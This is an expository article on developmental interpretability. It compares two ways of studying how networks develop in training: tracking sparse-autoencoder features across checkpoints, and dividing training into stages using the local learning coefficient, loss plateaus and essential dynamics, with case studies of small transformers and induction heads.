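# Feature tracking across training checkpoints and loss-landscape detection of developmental stages

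## Two ways of watching a network develop

Researchers can study how a neural network develops during training in two ways. One treats the network as a point moving over the loss landscape, a surface whose height is the network's loss, and divides training into stages by the shape of the surface, the loss, or the path of the network's outputs. The other tracks the network's internal features across saved checkpoints and records which appear, persist and vanish. Nobody has yet shown how closely the results of the two methods match for the same training run.

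Most research on the internals of neural networks examines them after training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this leaves out the causes of what researchers find. One of their examples is the selective neuron, which responds to a single class of image. Such neurons once seemed a promising way to understand a network. Later work found that they harm performance, and a further study explained that this is because they are leftovers from early training. Studying only the final network could not have shown where they came from.

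### Training, loss and checkpoints

A network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights stay the same for every input until training changes them. The activations are the intermediate results of the computation, and they differ from one input to the next. A small language model may have 70 million weights, while the activation vector that passes between its layers at each position in the text holds only 512 numbers. The surface in the first kind of measurement is defined over the weights, whereas features are directions among the activations.

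A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many texts. A correct token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69. One to which it gave a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Training lowers this average by gradient descent, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write as

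θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the weights, and a training run traces a path across it. In practice this path is noisy, because each step uses a gradient estimated from a new batch of text.

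Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and loss value during training. Storage is the practical limit, so researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at chosen moments.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the most widely used public series of checkpoints in *Pythia*. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), once on a large collection of mostly English text and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All the models for a given collection were trained on the same data in the same order, and the accompanying tools let anyone rebuild the batch used at any step. Each model has 154 checkpoints, taken at initialisation, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on by doubling up to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens and the whole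 run about 300 billion.

The suite has since grown. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how models learn to handle ambiguous words, describes a series that starts at 14 million parameters and includes nine extra training runs of a given model from different random seeds, so researchers can check whether an event in one run recurs in others. The study used all 154 checkpoints for the 14-million-parameter model but only 20 for the larger ones. Researchers often use only some of the available checkpoints, and they can't exactly date an event that falls between two of the ones they chose.

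### Features and how researchers find them

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. When the property is present, the activation vector has a large component along that direction. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so a feature usually doesn't have a neuron to itself.

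In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained the network to pass five features through two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network placed the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them like the points of a pentagon.

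Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A threshold after the readout can remove readings that small, and the scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. Interference is much easier to avoid in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two features share a single dimension, a decoder with a threshold recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any linear decoder loses at least half the variance of each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that it remains a hypothesis that large language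 models store their features this way, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

If features do overlap, finding them requires a tool that can unmix them. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to Pythia-70M among other models. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of coefficients c, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions f, one for each coefficient. Training minimises

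‖x − Σ c_j f_j‖² + α Σ |c_j|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them. The directions f_j form the dictionary. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so a dictionary eight times as wide would hold 4,096 candidate features.

SAE features are best treated as candidates, particularly in work on training. SAEs also yield plausible-looking features when researchers apply them to a network with random weights, which the position paper by Biderman and colleagues cites as a reason for doubt. Relatedly, Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An interpretable feature at some checkpoint is therefore weak evidence on its own that training has built anything there.

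Features are also hard to match across checkpoints. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of a dictionary is arbitrary, so the seventeenth feature of one SAE has no connection with the seventeenth of another. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can even learn different features from the same activations. Comparing the internals of two or more versions of a model to find what changed is called model diffing. Early applications mostly compared a model with its fine-tuned version, whereas a series of checkpoints requires many such comparisons. One solution is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once so that they share a single numbering of features.

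Model diffing produces false positives. Barez and colleagues explain that a feature's direction can rotate during training, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated old feature from a new one. They advise treating any finding that a feature is exclusive to one version as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

### The induction circuit

Studies of training often discuss attention heads. Modern language models are transformers, which keep an activation vector at every position in the text, and attention heads carry information between these positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier position, uses the weights to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current one. A circuit is a group of such components that together perform one computation.

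The induction circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate its effect with the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat ...". The first head copies into each position the identity of the previous token, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the other head, called the induction head, attends mostly to positions that follow an earlier "cat". Here that is the position of "sat", so the head raises the probability that "sat" comes next. The same process then predicts "on", "the" and "mat". Because the process doesn't depend on which words are involved, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

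The circuit forms suddenly. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, this happened early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve showed a small bump. To test whether the circuit caused the improvement, the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise never improve in this way, did so, and deeper models improved sooner. The evidence that the circuit causes the improvement is strong for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large models.

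Later checkpoints in the Pythia series are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so an event as long as that window, 2.5 billion tokens, would contain only one or two of them. That is enough to establish that something happened, but hardly enough to put the parts of the event in order.

### Developmental interpretability and interpretability over time

Sudden formation of this kind inspired *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a field that "studies how structure incrementally emerges through phase transitions during training". Its two main examples were induction heads and toy models of superposition. The field's name alludes to developmental biology, which explains an organism through the stages of its development.

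"Phase transition" is used here as a technical term from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe founded this branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same function. A Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over all possible weights, rather than a single set, and updates it as data come in. The theory predicts that this distribution can jump from one region of weight space to another with a different balance between accuracy and complexity. The geometry of the loss landscape governs these jumps.

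The group that coined "developmental interpretability" now reserves the term for a particular method. They replace gradient descent, which is hard to describe, with an idealised Bayesian learner that is easy to describe but hard to run. They then use singular learning theory to derive predictions and measurement tools for the idealised learner, and apply both to real training runs. The basic tool is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how freely the weights can change near a given point without changing the loss. Researchers can learn little from a single LLC measurement but much more from a curve of them across checkpoints, which was a practical reason for studying development.

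The method is most vulnerable to criticism for substituting an ideal learner for a real one. A training run follows a single set of weights, analogous to a single particle, and Hoogland and colleagues conceded in 2023 that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition in a single particle. They conjectured that sudden changes in training match the jumps in the Bayesian theory. Vanessa Kosoy, in a largely favourable review of their post, named the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and gradient descent as one of two missing pieces in the theory.

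Interpretability over time is an older and looser practice. Researchers take the tools they already use on finished models, such as SAEs, circuit analysis and behavioural tests, and apply them throughout training to see how structure forms. This does not require singular learning theory. Timaeus, the research organisation that grew out of the 2023 programme, points out that the theory's tools can also be used on a finished model without studying its development. Timaeus describes its own approach as top-down, starting with measures of how much structure a whole model contains and refining them towards its parts, whereas feature and circuit research builds up from small components.

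Researchers have not settled on what "developmental interpretability" covers. Barez and colleagues include feature discovery across checkpoints in it, and reserve "Interpretability Across Time" for research that aims to forecast and steer what a model becomes. They group research by purpose, but grouping it by method, as the narrower usage does, is more useful for asking whether the methods' results agree.

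### Three open questions

Researchers calculate a landscape measure from the weights and the loss, and use its curve over training to identify stage boundaries. To track features, they compare activations across checkpoints and list when each feature appears. The definitions of the two methods don't guarantee that these dates will match the stage boundaries.

1. Do stage boundaries coincide with bursts of feature formation, the intervals in which many more features appear than in the intervals around them? Hoogland and colleagues listed, among the ways their programme could fail, the possibility that large structures such as induction heads form in transitions while almost everything else arrives gradually. Stage boundaries would then pass over most features. There appears to be no study that took both measurements on the same checkpoints of one language model, so most of the evidence is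 indirect.

2. Why can a landscape measure not name what formed? Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide the training of a small language model into stages. They then needed separate tests of the model's predictions and attention heads to learn that it had acquired word pairs first, longer common phrases next and the induction circuit after that. Better instruments might remove the need for the second step, or the need might follow from what a landscape measure is.

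3. What would the two explain together that neither explains alone? The 2023 post hoped that detecting transitions would tell other interpretability tools "when and where to look". A fuller explanation of a transition would also have to identify the features involved, show that they make up a working mechanism, and give a reason why the mechanism formed at that point in training and not earlier or later.

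## Stage boundaries from the local learning coefficient

The most developed method for dividing training into stages by the shape of the loss landscape uses the local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers estimate the LLC at many checkpoints and place a stage boundary wherever its curve levels off. The usefulness of these boundaries depends on what the LLC measures, how well researchers can estimate it partway through training, and the reason for treating a plateau as a boundary.

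### Degeneracy as a rate of shrinking volume

Take a minimum w* of the loss and a small tolerance ε. Some nearby settings of the weights have a loss within ε of the loss at w*, and together they fill a volume V(ε). As the tolerance tightens, this volume shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC, written λ, as the exponent that governs the shrinking:

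V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ.

Here c is a constant. At some minima the formula also has a logarithmic factor, which doesn't affect λ.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the weights within the tolerance ε fill the interval |w| ≤ ε^(1/2). Its length is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC, which is the exponent of ε, is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times tighter shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. The weight can move much further from the minimum of w⁴ than from the minimum of w² before the loss rises noticeably. This is called degeneracy, and a lower LLC indicates more of it.

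The contributions of independent directions add up. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. The LLC of a model with d weights is therefore at most d/2, and doubling the LLC gives a rough count of the weights that matter. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as a measure of complexity, the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

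An older way to measure flatness uses the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. The second derivative of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at the minimum. It is also zero for a weight that has no effect on the loss, so the Hessian can't distinguish the two cases, although the first contributes 1/4 to the LLC and the second contributes 0. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a version of the study of language-model stages introduced above, gives an example with two weights. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. Conversely, 100w² curves a hundred times as sharply as w² but has the same LLC. The LLC and curvature therefore measure different properties, and they can move in opposite directions during training.

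### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move randomly around w*:

λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*)).

In this formula ℓ is the loss on the data, n is the number of training examples, and β is an inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the random movement favours low loss. E denotes an average over weights drawn with probability proportional to

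exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term in the exponent favours weights with low loss. The second keeps them close to w*, with localisation strength γ. If many weights near w* have nearly as low a loss, the average loss is barely higher than at w* and the estimate is low. Without localisation, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for the loss w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

Langevin sampling estimates the average E[ℓ(w)] as the mean loss along a chain of small weight changes that starts at the checkpoint. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards the checkpoint with a force proportional to γ, and adds Gaussian noise. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They used the same batches and the same noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape.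 The estimates took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about six for training the model.

Choosing the localisation strength involves a compromise. If γ is too small, the chain can escape to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate may then turn negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. If γ is too large, the chain barely moves. A single direction with loss ½hw² shows how much this matters. Its LLC is 1/2 for any positive curvature h, but a localised sampler gives

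½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7 and γ to 100 for the language model. With these values, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half of its proper share, and one with a curvature of 0.1 contributes only about 0.01, so in practice the estimate depends on curvature. In theory, nβ should also be n/log n, which is about 324,000 for the 5 million sequences in this training run, but Hoogland and colleagues chose a much smaller value because large ones force the sampler to take tiny steps. These departures from theory are a good reason to focus on the shape of an LLC curve and give little weight to its absolute height.

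Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in succession with nothing nonlinear in between. Mathematicians have worked out the LLCs of these networks exactly, and the estimates were close to the true values in networks with up to 100 million parameters.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) later compared five samplers on the same kind of network and found problems with the plain Langevin method that Hoogland and colleagues used. At the step sizes where this method could match the true values, a significant fraction of its estimates diverged. It also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima, though it was accurate at less degenerate ones. Because degeneracy changes during training, this error could distort the shape of an LLC curve as well as its height. On attention heads in a small language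 model, the plain method could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning. A variant that adapts the step size to each weight gave more consistent curves.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the LLC requires w* to be a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually far from one, because the loss is still falling. The formula still gives a value at these checkpoints, and such values make up most of an LLC curve.

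Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this and respond mainly with empirical evidence. Lau and colleagues had recovered the right values at weights found by gradient descent, which need not be exact minima. Earlier experiments on small autoencoders (toy models of superposition) had given sensible estimates throughout training. In the new experiments, the estimates were stable once the localisation was strong enough. Hoogland and colleagues still find it surprising that the method works far from a minimum. They speculate that the estimate might be the true LLC of a different surface that has a critical point at the current checkpoint.

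Stability is weaker than accuracy. A tightly localised sampler can give steady readings of a quantity that isn't the LLC, and Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out a case in which this happens. Suppose that the loss around the checkpoint is a straight slope with gradient g and no curvature. The sampler drifts downhill until the pull towards the checkpoint stops it, and the estimate comes out at

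−(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ.

With the settings for the language model above, a gradient of length 1 would give −4.7. Cai also measured the effect in five small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. After the first pass through the data, the conventional estimate averaged −3,161. It became positive only between the eighth and ninth passes, and by the hundredth it had reached 373.

Cai calls the quantity a finite-scale response when the checkpoint is not a minimum. This is the safest interpretation of a curve from the middle of training, which shows how the loss responds to random changes of a chosen size. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the estimator to agents trained by reward, likewise justifies treating the result as an approximate LLC near a local minimum. A change in the response can still be a useful sign that the model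 has changed, but it may come from the slope at the checkpoint, curvature or degeneracy, and the curve alone doesn't separate them.

### Why the LLC might mark stages

The reason to look for stages in the LLC comes from singular learning theory. The share of an ideal Bayesian learner's probability that falls around a particular minimum depends on the free energy F of that neighbourhood, which is the negative logarithm of the share, up to a constant. For n examples, Watanabe's formula gives approximately

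F = nℓ + λ log n.

The neighbourhood with the lowest free energy receives most of the probability. The first term penalises loss and the second penalises complexity. Since n grows faster than log n, loss matters more relative to complexity as data accumulate.

Suppose minimum B has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher than a simpler minimum A. With n training examples, B's lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.01n, and its higher LLC gives it a penalty of 10 log n. With 5,000 examples the advantage is 50 and the penalty is 85, so the learner favours A. The two minima tie near n = 9,100, where the advantage and penalty are both about 91. With 20,000 examples the advantage is 200 and the penalty is 99, so the learner strongly favours B.

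The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The odds go from about 85 to 1 in favour of A five hundred examples before the tie to about 85 to 1 in favour of B five hundred examples after it. The smaller terms omitted from the formula could move the tie, but they would not make the switch gradual. If a learner went through a series of such switches, its loss would fall and its LLC would rise in steps.

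Applying this to gradient descent relies on several unproven steps. In the formula, n is the amount of data the learner conditions on, whereas the horizontal axis of a training curve is the number of updates. The two are easy to confuse when a model sees each example only once, but a gradient update is not a Bayesian update. The formula also compares A and B without accounting for the path between them. An ideal learner can shift its probability from A to B however high the loss is in between, but a training run has to move there step by step and may get stuck.

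Recent studies, including *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), still treat the connection as a modelling assumption. Successful predictions support the analogy but don't explain why it holds.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, supplies part of the missing theory. Larsson studies where a noisy version of gradient descent goes when it starts at zero loss. If the loss is w₁⁴w₂², every point on either axis has zero loss. A point on the w₁ axis away from the origin has an LLC of 1/2, because moving off the axis raises the loss quadratically. On the w₂ axis the rise is quartic and the LLC is 1/4. An informal calculation indicates that a process starting on the w₁ axis drifts to the crossing and then stays on the w₂ axis. Larsson's general result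 agrees with this. The noise pushes the weights towards more degenerate regions, and the push becomes extremely strong close to them.

This result describes a candidate for the limiting behaviour, but Larsson does not prove that the process converges to it. It assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary training. It also assumes a loss measured on a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns the loss on the true distribution as data accumulate. The result covers only movement among equally good solutions, so at most it helps to explain a fall in the LLC while the loss hardly changes. The staircase of rising LLC would need a different argument.

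### The plateau rule

Hoogland and colleagues divide an LLC curve into stages with a fixed procedure. They first smooth the curve by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model for curves. They then compute the slope of the smoothed curve against the logarithm of training time, because both the loss and the LLC change more slowly as training goes on. A boundary is a checkpoint where this slope is zero or nearly zero. A nearly zero slope counts only if its size is below a chosen tolerance and smaller than at neighbouring checkpoints, which prevents one plateau from producing several boundaries.

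A stage boundary is a point where the local learning coefficient curve pauses, and degeneracy changes between one boundary and the next. This follows from the Bayesian picture, in which the learner settles around one minimum before shifting to another. The boundary is easy to mistake for the point of change, because the everyday meaning of "transition" suggests it.

The stage boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance for treating a slope as zero. The slope is exactly zero at the same steps on a linear and a logarithmic time scale, but a slope that is close to zero on one scale may not be on the other. A slope of 0.001 per step equals 0.9 per unit of logarithmic time at step 900, and 17 at step 17,000.

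These choices matter more for some boundaries than for others. In the language model below, the curve starts to fall at step 6,500 and to rise again at step 8,500. These turning points don't depend on the tolerance, although heavy smoothing could erase the shallow dip between them. At steps 900 and 17,000, the curve only rises more slowly for a while, so whether these steps count as boundaries depends on how flat the curve has to be.

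### The language model

The language model is a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and about three million parameters. It has none of the MLP layers that usually alternate with attention. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had described the induction circuit in such models. They trained the model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, though most of their analysis used every hundredth step. The plateau rule divided training into five stages.

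| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Matched development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common phrases of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

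Each entry in the last column is based on a separate test. For LM1, the team counted how often each token follows any given token in the training data and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. The match was closest around step 900, when the model's score was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. After that, the model began to use earlier tokens as well as the current one, so its predictions moved away from these frequencies.

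To test LM2, the team zeroed the part of the model that encodes each token's position. Before step 900 this barely changed the loss, but afterwards it raised the loss by a growing amount. During LM2 the model also became much better at completing common sequences of three and four tokens, relative to its performance on ordinary text of the same length.

The induction circuit, which eventually consisted of two heads in the first layer and two in the second, formed over several stages. Near the start of LM2, the second-layer heads had already begun to read from the parts of the activation vector that the first-layer heads write to, although neither their attention patterns nor the model's output yet showed any induction. The first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. In LM4, the second-layer heads began to attend back to earlier occurrences of the current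 token, and the model got better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th. The LLC boundaries separate some parts of this process, but the circuit began to form well before the stages named after it.

The fall in the LLC during LM3 is unexplained. A lower LLC suggests a simpler model, yet the model was developing new mechanisms at the time. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be involved. Another possibility, based on Cai's calculation, is that the estimate fell because the gradient grew. If the loss is locally linear, a one-third increase in the gradient's squared length would be enough to lower the estimate by 1.57. Comparing the gradients at steps 6,500 and 8,500 would help show whether the model really became more degenerate.

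LM5 covers two thirds of training, and the loss falls almost as much as it does in LM4. The model must have learned something, but the team found no significant change in the structures and behaviours they measured. They expect only large-scale developments to show up as separate stages in the LLC of a whole model. Refined LLCs, which are estimated for single components or particular kinds of data, give more detail.

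The matches for the first four stages are informative but limited evidence, because Hoogland and colleagues looked for developments that would fit the stages and knew from earlier studies of similar models what to look for. They did not report how many randomly placed boundaries would match some development. Some probably would, because several measures change over a long run. The sharp minimum of the frequency score near step 900 is harder to attribute to chance than the gradual rise of attention scores across two stages.

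### The regression model

The second model learned an artificial task. Each sequence contains pairs of inputs and outputs, where the input x is a list of four numbers and the output y is a single number. To produce y, a hidden rule multiplies each number in x by its own coefficient, adds up the results and adds noise. The rule stays the same throughout a sequence but changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer it from earlier pairs in the sequence. The model is a two-layer transformer with about 50,000 parameters, this time with MLP layers. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps and estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints.

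| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Matched development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction without context |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learning the rule from the sequence |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse results on unusually large inputs; collapse of normalisation weights |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further collapse, spreading to earlier layers |
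| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

The hidden multipliers average zero over all sequences, so a model that doesn't use the context does best by always predicting zero. In LR1 the model's predictions shrank towards zero and were smallest slightly after the stage ended. In LR2 it learned to infer the rule, and the loss fell sharply while the LLC rose by 149. Up to this point the run resembles the Bayesian staircase, in which a learner moves to more complex solutions to gain accuracy.

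In LR3 and LR4, the LLC instead falls, by 12.3 and then by 44.1, while the loss hardly changes. Here the team did find a plausible mechanism in layer normalisation, which rescales an activation vector, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a fixed offset. During these stages, many of the layer normalisation weights just before the model's output shrank towards zero. Once such a weight reaches zero, the variable part of its entry no longer affects the prediction. If the offset is also zero, the later weights that multiply the entry can take any value without changing the loss. The LLC falls for each of those later weights that previously affected the loss.

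The collapse is striking because nothing in the training objective rewarded small weights. It also fits with a loss of robustness, since the model came to read its answer from a few entries of the activation vector and handled unusually large inputs less well. Hoogland and colleagues offer the collapse as only part of the explanation for the fall in the local learning coefficient. Their argument requires weights of exactly zero, but the real ones were only small. Several embeddings and attention heads also became simpler during the run, and how much each change contributed to the fall is unknown.

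Stages in which the LLC falls are also hard to reconcile with the theory. At equal loss, the free energy formula favours the minimum with the lower LLC, so an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer that minimum from the start rather than settle first on the more complex one. A training run, however, can find the more complex solution first because it is easier to reach, and then drift towards a simpler one. Larsson's result describes such a drift, though for a simpler process than the optimiser that trained this model.

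### How far the boundaries depend on the run and the method

Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, and in three of them the rule split LM5 in two. All five regression models went through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. The stages are therefore not specific to one run, but repetition can't rule out a systematic error in the estimator, since such an error would recur with every seed.

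At step 900, a one-layer language model began to use position, improved on common phrases and matched the simple token frequencies most closely, as the two-layer model did. But its LLC curve had an extra, earlier boundary and fell between steps 400 and 900, whereas the two-layer model's LLC rose until step 900. The team did not investigate why the one-layer curve differed.

For the regression model, the team also tested whether simpler measures would have revealed the same stages. They tracked the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues, which summarise the curvature of the loss. These revealed only one of the four boundaries. Curvature decreased from about step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and increased from about step 120,000 while the LLC was falling. The loss curve clearly showed the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000. The LLC was most useful for the boundaries at steps 126,000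 and 320,000, both of which border the stages that the Bayesian theory explains least well.

Two estimators derived from the same theory can also disagree, which is more troubling than a disagreement between curvature and the LLC, since those measure different things. Alongside the conventional estimate, Cai computed one based on how much the loss varies along the sampler's path, after removing the variation due to the choice of data batches. In all five digit classifiers, this second estimate fell to a minimum between passes 37 and 49 and then rose. The conventional estimate, averaged over the same networks, was higher at pass 40 than at pass 1 and higher still at pass 100, with no turning point. Under the plateau rule, the second estimate's minimum would mark a stage boundary in the middle of training, but the conventional estimate has no matching minimum.

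## Stage boundaries from loss plateaus and from essential dynamics

Researchers can also divide training into stages without the local learning coefficient (LLC). They can look for places where the loss stalls and then drops, or use essential dynamics, which follows the path of the network's outputs and looks for places where it turns. Both methods take less compute than estimating the LLC, but their boundaries have a different meaning from LLC boundaries and often fall at different steps.

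### Why a loss stalls and then drops

Deep linear networks give the clearest account of loss plateaus. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and has to learn to multiply by s. Its loss is ½(s − uv)². When both weights are zero, changing only one has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero. The loss falls only if both weights grow together. A point like this, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some direction, is called a saddle.

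If the weights start out equal and tiny, their product a = uv grows under gradient descent with very small steps as

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is small, its growth rate is proportional to a, so the network stays near the saddle for a while, then learns quickly, and slows down again as a approaches s. The product a reaches s/2 after a time of about ln(s/a₀)/(2s), where a₀ is its starting value.

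A larger linear network learns several patterns in this way. Suppose three independent patterns have strengths 4, 2 and 1, and each product starts at one millionth. The network half-learns them at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. The loss falls from 10.5 to 2.5, then to 0.5 and finally to 0, with a flat stretch before each drop. During each flat stretch, the network is close to a saddle where it has learned some patterns and none of the others. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

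The plateaus depend on the tiny starting weights. If each product starts at 0.1, the halfway times become 0.46, 0.74 and 1.10. The drops overlap and the loss falls smoothly, but the network still learns the same patterns in the same order. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against stages.

It is unclear how far this account applies to transformers. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, point out that the theoretical results for transformers assume simplified attention and initial weights near zero. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found no clear plateaus in their language model's loss in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the first version of their study of stages. They doubt that larger models pass close to saddles of the whole loss. Their working hypothesis is that parts of a model reach critical points (where the gradient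 is zero) for parts of the data.

Where a loss plateau exists, researchers usually date the transition by the drop that ends it. An LLC boundary instead marks a pause between changes, so the two dates can differ by the length of the plateau even if both curves level off together.

### The induction bump

The best-known event in a language model's loss curve is a bump that Olsson and colleagues observed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which coincided with the formation of induction heads. Loss normally falls more and more slowly, and the bump briefly interrupts this pattern. No one could have inferred from the loss curve alone that induction heads were forming.

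The position of the bump differs between training set-ups. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model on about 100,000 tokens per step, so the stages in which its previous-token and induction heads developed ran from about 0.65 to 1.7 billion tokens and ended before the window of Olsson and colleagues begins. The model also acquired its induction circuit without a clear plateau in the loss, so a search for plateaus would have missed this development.

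The loss has a practical advantage because developers can record it at every step, whereas saved checkpoints are often too far apart to show how an event like the bump unfolds.

### What happens inside a plateau

Small transformers that learn artificial tasks often have clear loss plateaus. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a model to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. Its loss stalled early in training and then dropped almost to the optimum, with no change in the training procedure. The model copied its input before the drop and predicted the missing entries accurately afterward.

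Gopalani and Hu looked more closely at the plateau. In their main task, the model reads 16 numbers and produces 16 more. The first output repeats the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. For example, the input 3, 5, 14 gives 3, 8, 2. The model has one layer with one attention head and trains on new examples at every step, so it can't be memorising a fixed dataset during the plateau.

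The model soon learned to copy the first number, the easiest part of the task. At the other positions it mostly repeated itself, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80 percent of its outputs were the same as the next output. The activation vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction).

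Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the inputs needed for each output. It rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run, and it was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly moving. The drop in loss therefore marks when the new mechanism began to improve the model's predictions, some time after it had begun to form.

Their interventions support a causal role for attention. When they multiplied the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start, the model learned faster and the similarity peaked at only about 0.6. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted longer. The plateau disappeared when they gave a new model the attention weights and embeddings of a trained one and trained only the remaining layers. It remained when they supplied the trained MLP or embeddings without the attention weights. It is still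 unknown why models are slow to learn attention in these tasks.

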